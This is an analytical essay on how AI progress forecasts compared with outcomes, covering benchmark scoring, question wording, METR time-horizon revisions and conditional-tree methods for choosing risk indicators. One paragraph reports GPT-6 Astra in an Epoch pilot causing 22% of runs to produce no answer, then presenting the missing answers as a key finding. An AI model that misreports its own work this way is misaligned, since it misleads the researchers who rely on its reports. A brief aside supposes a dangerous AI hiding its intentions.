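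The apparent size of the miss also depends on how METR analyses its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28–47%, which would lift the Mythos figure to 4–4.6 hours. But the same correction would also have raised the baseline on LEAP's form, and panellists would presumably have given higher forecasts.

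### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a year and a half of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
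|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard, newly written maths problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
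| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his FrontierMath forecast was still 62 points too low with three months left. He had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. The 2054 date, from the December 2024 ESPAI round, was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027.

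He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the older one. He also assumed that scores rise by a fixed number of points in each period. If a model's score on a test goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% after another year, while doubling every six months gives 16%. The second method has worked better for low scores.

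The review covers one person's selection of AI benchmark forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given.

Other groups underestimated progress on some benchmarks but not all. In a survey reported by Epoch AI, 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, they forecast 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high on one coding test (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%). Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 did worse on FrontierMath.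 *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% made their median for the end of 2025 out of date before 2025 began.

Some Metaculus forecasts overestimated AI progress. For the first date in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast was 76.3, but the result was 69.6, below the community's 50% interval. The XPT's participants had forecast too low on the same test. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus AI tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

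Since 2022, panels made up mostly of generalists have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with checkable answers. People who follow AI closely and expect a lot of it were more accurate for at least one year. This evidence is too narrow to justify adjusting every AI forecast toward faster progress.

Even the forecasters who expected most from AI can look too fast or too slow, depending on how their predictions are scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about eighteen months. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. By July 2026, with more data, their preferred estimate had risen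 to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was far too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### How wording changes the score

FRI counted the IMO question as settled in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard. Other questions about the same contest added a condition and got different results. The prediction-market question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that at least some members of the public could have used the winning system, and it resolved as "no" on 29 July. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open, with an estimated date of August 2026. In November 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that an openly released model could now match the gold scores, though its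 developers had tested it on that summer's problems after the contest.

A forecaster who said in 2022 that AI had almost no chance of IMO gold by summer 2025 was badly wrong under one wording of the question and right under two others. All three questions are reasonable, but the XPT's version measures what the best laboratories can do, while the other two measure what is available to everyone else.

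Wording can also affect whether forecasts are too high or too low. The XPT's participants underestimated QuALITY scores, but on a Metaculus question that elifland (2022) posted, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, the community predicted 80.6 and the result was 69.7. That question used only the harder items and stricter scoring. The forecasts also differed in timing, since Metaculus forecasters could update their answers until the question closed, while the XPT's forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release.

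The answer to a question about the "best score" depends on whether anyone has tested the best model. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

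#### Revenue

A company's reported revenue depends on how it counts sales made through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use OpenAI's models and the provider keeps $30, OpenAI could record $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or $70 of revenue. In September 2026 the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Without counting them in full, the figure was about $50 billion.

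The superforecasters' $90 billion for the two companies was too low with either figure for OpenAI. Adding Anthropic's roughly $65 billion gives $135 billion with the higher figure and $115 billion with the lower one. The forecast was for December, so it missed by at least 50% or 28%, respectively. It could still prove right if the question's rules also excluded the partners' share of Anthropic's sales and that share was more than $25 billion.

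The word "annualised" matters even more, since it usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their annualised revenue had been about $6.4 billion at the start of the year. If it grew at a steady rate, the companies took in about $15.4 billion in 2025, so the median forecast would have been almost exactly right as an estimate of the year's total.

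Epoch AI doubts that many people misread the question as asking about full-year revenue. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague. The form also gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct baseline was $6.4 billion. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled it to $19.2 billion, so the correction would have closed only part of the gap between the forecasts and the actual figure.

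#### Code written by AI

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as a miss. That autumn, Amodei said it was already true inside Anthropic. Both the grade and his claim can be right, because he didn't specify in the forecast whose code he meant.

The answer can depend heavily on whose code the question counts. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at the leading AI companies, which produce 1% of the world's code, and 30% of the code everywhere else. AI's share of the world's code is then about 31%. A question writer would also have to say whether to count lines that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool, code that people rewrite before using, and throwaway scripts that nobody would have written without AI. Counting throwaway scripts could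 raise the share sharply even if people did as much programming as before.

The natural reading of "90% of the code" is probably all code, or at least code at ordinary software companies, and on that reading Amodei was wrong. But a forecast is hard to score if the forecaster can choose afterwards which group it covers. The XPT's forecasters could not reinterpret their forecasts this way, which is one reason their record looks worse than that of people who made vaguer statements.

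#### Rules that change before the deadline

Forecasts can also become impossible to score when a company drops the measure they depend on. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. OpenAI removed one of these areas, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the median forecast of 40%. OpenAI did raise its ratings in the other three areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the median forecast had been 30%. OpenAI rates its own models, and some forecasters had guessed that it would be reluctant to report an increase.

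People also disagree about whether older milestones have been met. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one commenter judged from a few quick tests of ChatGPT that machine translation had matched bilingual people. The same commenter was stricter about the computer game StarCraft and thought AI had not yet met that milestone, because the best system could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Whether the dates AI researchers gave in 2016 were too early or too late depends partly on such judgments.

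### Accuracy on benchmarks and beliefs about catastrophe

To see whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, FRI divided XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, or that 38 questions are too few to reveal a modest relationship. Many of the questions also did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones, because always predicting no change did well on them. Short-run accuracy may be weak evidence about extinction risk, since an algorithm that extends a trend line was as accurate as individual superforecasters but produces no estimate of whether AI will kill everyone.

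In the survey that Epoch AI scored, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is.

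Several further steps separate a high test score from a catastrophe, and most of them have nothing to do with how well a model does mathematics. Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 started from a 65% chance that people will be able to build the relevant systems. If the benchmark results of the past four years had raised that 65% to 100% and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise to about 7.7%. The rest of the estimate depends on whether people can make such systems safe, whether they deploy unsafe ones, and what those systems then do.

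Faster progress could also affect those steps, because it leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare. So the benchmark surprises are a reason to raise risk estimates, perhaps by a lot for anyone whose low estimate rested mainly on slow progress. They are a weaker reason for the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, who already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century and mainly doubted other steps.

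FRI can score its next batch of XPT questions in 2030, and one of them is more directly relevant to AI risk than a maths test is. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he has, both groups will have made a serious error, and the superforecasters' will be larger. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be almost the same, and FRI will learn very little from them about which group understands AI better.

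## When indicators stop tracking the concern

Most scored AI forecasts are about benchmarks, because benchmark results are easy to look up. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of how close humans are to losing control of AI. Questions that are easier to settle may be further from what people care about, which is the trade-off between rigour and relevance that Karger and colleagues described.

Karger and colleagues give an example in which the concern is that AI will cause major upheaval in office work by about 2040, and experts in 2015 chose three near-term events as early signs of it. They say that the simplest clusters of indicators rest on informed observers' hunches, and that tracking the events helps only if they really are precursors.

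An estimate of how strongly an indicator predicts an outcome can be right when someone makes it and wrong a few years later, which is how indicator drift happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will replace most office workers by 2040. She thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing a certain exam by 2026 if AI is going to replace them, and a 20% chance if it isn't. When a model passes, her odds rise fourfold and her forecast goes from 10% to about 31%. Then she learns that AI companies have trained their models on similar exams, so a pass was 50% likely even if AI isn't going to replace most office workers. With that figure, the pass raises her forecast from 10% to only about 15%. If a pass was equally likely either way, it shouldn't change her forecast at all.

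AI indicators have stopped tracking the concern in at least four ways. Models have become too capable for some tests to measure, results have depended on the rule for passing, scores have diverged from performance on real work, and the people who run a measure have changed it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a set of unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test). OpenAI says these scores reach the upper limit of what the tests can measure. A forecasting question about such a test can still be resolved clearly, but a much better model would get about the same score.

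Metaculus's two AGI questions have held up less well over time. The easier one asks for the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. Metaculus defines this as "a single unified software system" that meets four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

| Requirement | Progress |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in conversation that it is the human | No official test to enter, since the Loebner contest last ran in 2019 |
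| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to | Language models passed 90% on the original questions around 2020 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the 89th percentile in 2023 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have done it with far more play |

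The written tests stopped being a serious obstacle years ago, but the Turing test, the Atari game and the requirement that one system do everything remain. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, one trader bet against the milestone arriving by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game and the "unified system" rule.

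Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gives the Metaculus median as 18 October 2025 when the market opened. By September 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 12 November 2027 from 1,516 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2025 to June 2032. The median had moved about two years later, although the milestone includes school-level maths and AI systems had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

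By 2025 the median for the harder question had moved eight years the other way, to 2031. Forecasters of the easier question were probably predicting whether anyone would assemble its four tests and run one system through them, since forecasters are unlikely to have become more optimistic about general AI and more pessimistic about the SAT and an Atari game. A company whose model is already useful has little reason to run those tests, so the easier question may resolve long after AI has passed the level of ability its writers had in mind.

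The question could also resolve too early. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, suggests that someone could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd questions and the Atari game. A single network would then do all the tasks, as the rules require, but it might be worse than before at everything else. The commenter sees this as a reason not to treat the forecast date as a forecast of danger.

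The harder question adds a two-hour hostile Turing test, a robot that can build a model car from instructions, and tougher exams in academic subjects and programming. Its resolution rules, which Manifold reproduces, allow three routes to a "yes". Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two experts he chooses can vote for it. Under the second route, a company could settle the question by announcement. When Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it quoted "Greg", presumably OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, as saying that AGI is here. That claim doesn't settle the question because it doesn't cover the model car task.

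Some people doubt that the harder question is hard enough. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets Metaculus' criteria. That figure is a handful of traders' prediction of one person's future opinion, so it is hardly evidence about AI. But it shows that readers can doubt a question's link to the concern before any system has met the criteria.

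### What counts as a pass

The same test can also give different results depending on how often a model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

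The usual headline score is the chance that a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model gets at least one answer right in 16 tries, four on each of the four questions in a group, and the chance that it gets all 16 right. The table gives the results for five models.

| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
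| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.1% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

Under the strictest rule, which requires all 16 tries to be right, the top five models averaged 86%. The same models scored between 96% and 98% on one try. A forecasting question could have asked whether a model would score 90% on this exam by the end of 2026. Twelve of the 18 models meet that standard on one try, but only GPT-6.2 Astra meets it when all 16 tries must be right. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol beats Gemini 4 Carbon on one try and loses to it on 16, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

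The strict rule is severe because it multiplies the chances of success across the questions in a group. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the estimated chance that four tries would all succeed is C(c,4)/C(6,4), the number of ways to pick four right answers divided by the number of ways to pick any four. One mistake in six gives 5/15, or a third. So a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a group scores 33% for that group, although 96% of its answers were right.

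A forecaster also can't work out the strict score from the ordinary one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, a 97.8% success rate would give it about a 70% chance of getting 16 right in a row. Its strict score was 92.4% because its mistakes were mostly on a few questions it nearly always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

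Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a calibration panel had gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable AI is at simple tasks in general. The figure also has no human equivalent, because nobody asked people the same questions repeatedly. On one question from each group, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on one try.

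The most relevant scoring rule depends on the concern. A hospital that wants to let an AI system work without supervision needs it to be right every time, so the strict score matters more. Someone using a model to break into computers can retry until an attempt works, so the chance of succeeding at least once is more relevant. A drop from 98% to 86% would do little to reassure someone worried about such attacks.

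### Benchmark scores and paid work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also begun to test models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and to grade the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models were also nearly level on the index, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

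That agreement did not hold for the next pair of models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were again roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. A forecaster using the index to predict which model could do more of Epoch's work would have been about right in October but badly wrong in November.

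Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results diverge from performance at work. Benchmark designers often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones, without comparing it with what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train models for the benchmark, as a school might coach pupils for the SAT.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say that every piece of that work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who hadn't checked the set-up might have published the mistake, which could do more damage than leaving the task undone.

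Epoch's test has its own problems as an indicator. It has few tasks, and it reflects the standards of one research organisation. Its contents also change as AI improves. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for an organisation that wants to know what is left for people to do. But if a test drops each task that AI masters, its average can stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

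Other work-based tests rank models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, although they considered it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, which someone who wants to know how AI will affect the whole labour market might want included. People who design work-based tests therefore also have to decide whose work to include.

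The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work, since its tasks are real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of projects at the index's launch and that Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%. Some of this rise may be due to better software around the models, which the center also improved. A generation of models near the maximum score on several well-known benchmarks still failed about five in six freelance projects.

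### The changing time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is probably the most influential indicator in AI forecasting. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts using METR's chart of this measure as proof that AGI is close, and people worried about safety using it as proof that disaster is close. The article points out that METR's tasks are limited to programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

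The measure has also changed while people were relying on it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR wanted to include more long tasks and remove tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
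| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks that METR had timed people doing | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

None of these models had changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the estimate for that version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. Most of the new estimates are within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones, and METR attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and random noise. It thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

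Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 with the old horizon and doubling time puts a one-month horizon (about 167 hours of full-time work) about 28 months after that model. The new horizon and doubling time put it about 21 months after. A forecaster who used METR's chart before and after the revision would have moved the forecast more than six months earlier, even though no model had improved.

As models completed more of the tasks, other choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The same month, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close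 to the best estimate for the previous record holder, and the upper end is longer than a working week.

METR then moved to harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November post. The new set also includes work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which lets companies train models by trial and error, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

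These results bear on whether a long time horizon means that AI can replace programmers. The AI Futures Project at first relied on time horizons to predict when AI would reach its Automated Coder milestone. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. An AI could complete ever longer METR-style tasks and still lack something a company needs from its engineers.

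Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate AI's uplift to programmers. The level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is less uncertain on this measure, but the present level is much disputed. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April, the average answer was 4, which Lifland and colleagues suspect is an overestimate. Under the project's simple formula, Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 gave May 2028, while 4 gives about September 2027 and 1.2 gives about May 2029.

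### A virology exam and a laboratory trial

For biological weapons, the gap between indicator and concern affects safety policy directly. In a 2025 study, FRI asked specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already had by the time FRI published the study.

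Taken literally, this means that the specialists should have raised their estimates fivefold at once. Whether they should have depends on how well a written test predicts what a person with an AI model can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with the help of AI models and some without. The AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the set.

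This is good evidence that a model can match experts on paper without making beginners competent in the lab. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all, because very few people in either group finished the whole set, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit. The trial also doesn't contradict the specialists' 1.5% estimate, which covered everyone who might cause an epidemic, including people with laboratory training, who may benefit more from good written advice than novices do.

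The comparison is also limited because the trial tested models from mid-2025. The longest time horizons have grown roughly tenfold since then, though the set of tasks used to measure them has also changed. A better model might give clearer instructions or notice a novice's mistakes sooner, or laboratory skill might still be the obstacle. The trial can't show which, because nobody in it used a newer model.

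Realistic measures make forecasting questions harder to settle, and they are also slow. Researchers can give a new model a written exam in a day, but a laboratory trial takes months to run and months more to publish, so its results describe models that companies have since replaced.

### What a drifting indicator can still show

Forecasters who kept using a flawed indicator have sometimes done well, so these cases may not be a reason to ignore benchmarks. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. When the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, she knew that the task set was nearly saturated and that the interval was very wide, but she still concluded that her forecast was much too low. In November, with six weeks of the year left, METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours, which was above her January median. The tasks had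 changed by then, so this is not a clean test, but she was right to update on a noisy estimate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues took a similar view in their spring update, calling the METR trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects instead to people posting the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Both positions are reasonable, because time horizons on software tasks can be good evidence about software but poor evidence about other office work, such as accountancy.

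The growth rate has also changed less across revisions than the individual figures have. A forum post about the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November also works out to about tenfold a year. If the earlier speed-up had come only from the choice of tasks, a new and harder set would probably have given a different rate.

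Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why even a steady trend is hard to interpret. A rise of one degree means the same amount of warming anywhere on a temperature scale, but AI capability has no scale with equal steps. A small step on a benchmark could be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Claims that AI progress is exponential, or has hit a wall, therefore depend on the chosen measure. A claim that one model is better than another requires only a correct ranking, and benchmark rankings are usually correct when the difference is large. When two models are close, a tied score can hide a substantial difference in how well they perform at work, as Epoch's November comparison showed.

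Forecasters can also check one indicator against others. Lifland and colleagues found that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which they took as somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the three are not independent. Companies earn much of their AI revenue from tools that speed up programmers, and METR measures time horizons on tasks that are mostly programming. By the standard Karger and colleagues set for a cluster of indicators, three measures that mostly reflect coding progress count for little more than one.

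Forecasters also can't correct for drift by discounting every indicator equally, because that would correct the ones that overstate AI progress but make the ones that understate it less accurate. The virology exam seems to have overstated what mid-2025 models could do for novices, and AI does better on benchmarks than on paid work. In the other direction, Metaculus's easier AGI question had not resolved by September 2025, although AI had far surpassed its maths requirement, and a test can't measure further progress once scores reach its ceiling.

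When an indicator drifts, it is also sometimes worth looking at a different part of the same evidence. Once nearly every new model passes an exam, another pass is almost worthless as a sign of fast progress, but a failure is surprising and worth investigating. The Remote Labor Index is more useful for now. The best result the Center for AI Safety reported still falls short on about 84% of its projects, so either a sharp rise or a stall over the next year would help forecasters judge whether AI is close to replacing freelance workers.

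## Ways of choosing questions that bear on the risk

Even before any drift, an indicator can't show who is right about long-run risk if both sides expect the same result. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT participants who were most and least concerned about AI risk, it found that they disagreed sharply about extinction by 2100 but agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) concluded that at least some of the questions had not worked as predictors of extinction.

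If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give a 30% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030, the result will give an onlooker no reason to trust one more than the other. If the worried forecaster had said 60% and the sceptic 20%, a pass would triple the onlooker's odds that the worried forecaster understands AI better, and a failure would halve them.

Both forecasters could still learn from a test they agree about, since each might double her estimate of extinction if AI passes. An event that would change people's estimates doesn't necessarily show whose estimate was better, so question writers have to look for each property separately.

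It is unclear why the two groups agreed about the near future. Karger and colleagues report in their account of the tournament that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. But someone could also make such forecasts because she believes the danger will arrive late and without warning, since a dangerous AI would hide its intentions. She would expect an ordinary 2030, so no question about 2030 could distinguish her from a sceptic.

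### Conditional trees

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed choosing indicators with a conditional tree, a diagram of events that would each change the probability of a final outcome. The first event in their invented example is AI scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and the second is the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if both happen and 1% if neither does. Their example of a useless tree starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, because the result has no effect on the later answers.

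*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to AI risk, using interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as in the XPT. The interviewers then asked for events at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 that would raise that probability the most. Each interviewee chose the best one and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. They usually did the same for 2050 and 2070, assuming each time that the earlier events had happened. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

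FRI staff then turned the interviewees' rough ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had suggested the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category defined by Joseph Carlsmith. The finished question counts this as having happened if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. The staff also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions whose answers were nearly certain.

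To cut the list down, eight superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% spent about a minute on each question. Five people who knew the views of worried experts also picked questions on the experts' behalf. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes each on 13 of the interview questions and on ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven worried experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, each rated three or six randomly chosen questions.

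### Value of information

For every question, respondents gave the probability of the indicator event and the probability of extinction if the event happened. These two probabilities, combined with a respondent's overall estimate of the risk, imply an estimate of the risk if the event does not happen.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5%. She thinks an indicator event is 20% likely, and that the risk would be 15% if it happened. Those cases account for 3 percentage points of her 5% (20% of 15%). The other 2 points must come from the 80% of cases in which the event doesn't happen, so the risk in those cases is 2.5% (2 ÷ 0.8). She has a 20% chance of raising her estimate by 10 points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 2.5 points, so the average size of the shift is 4 points.

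That average shift is easy to understand, but McCaslin and colleagues use a different measure for their rankings. Writing U for the final outcome and c for the indicator event, they define the value of information as

VOI = P(c) · KL[P(U|c) ‖ P(U)] + P(¬c) · KL[P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U)]

where P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens and ¬c means that c doesn't happen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability is from an old one. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from p to q, it is

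KL[q ‖ p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

They then divide the VOI by its maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. This maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is now the forecaster's overall estimate of the risk. In the example, the indicator's VOI is about 10% of the maximum.

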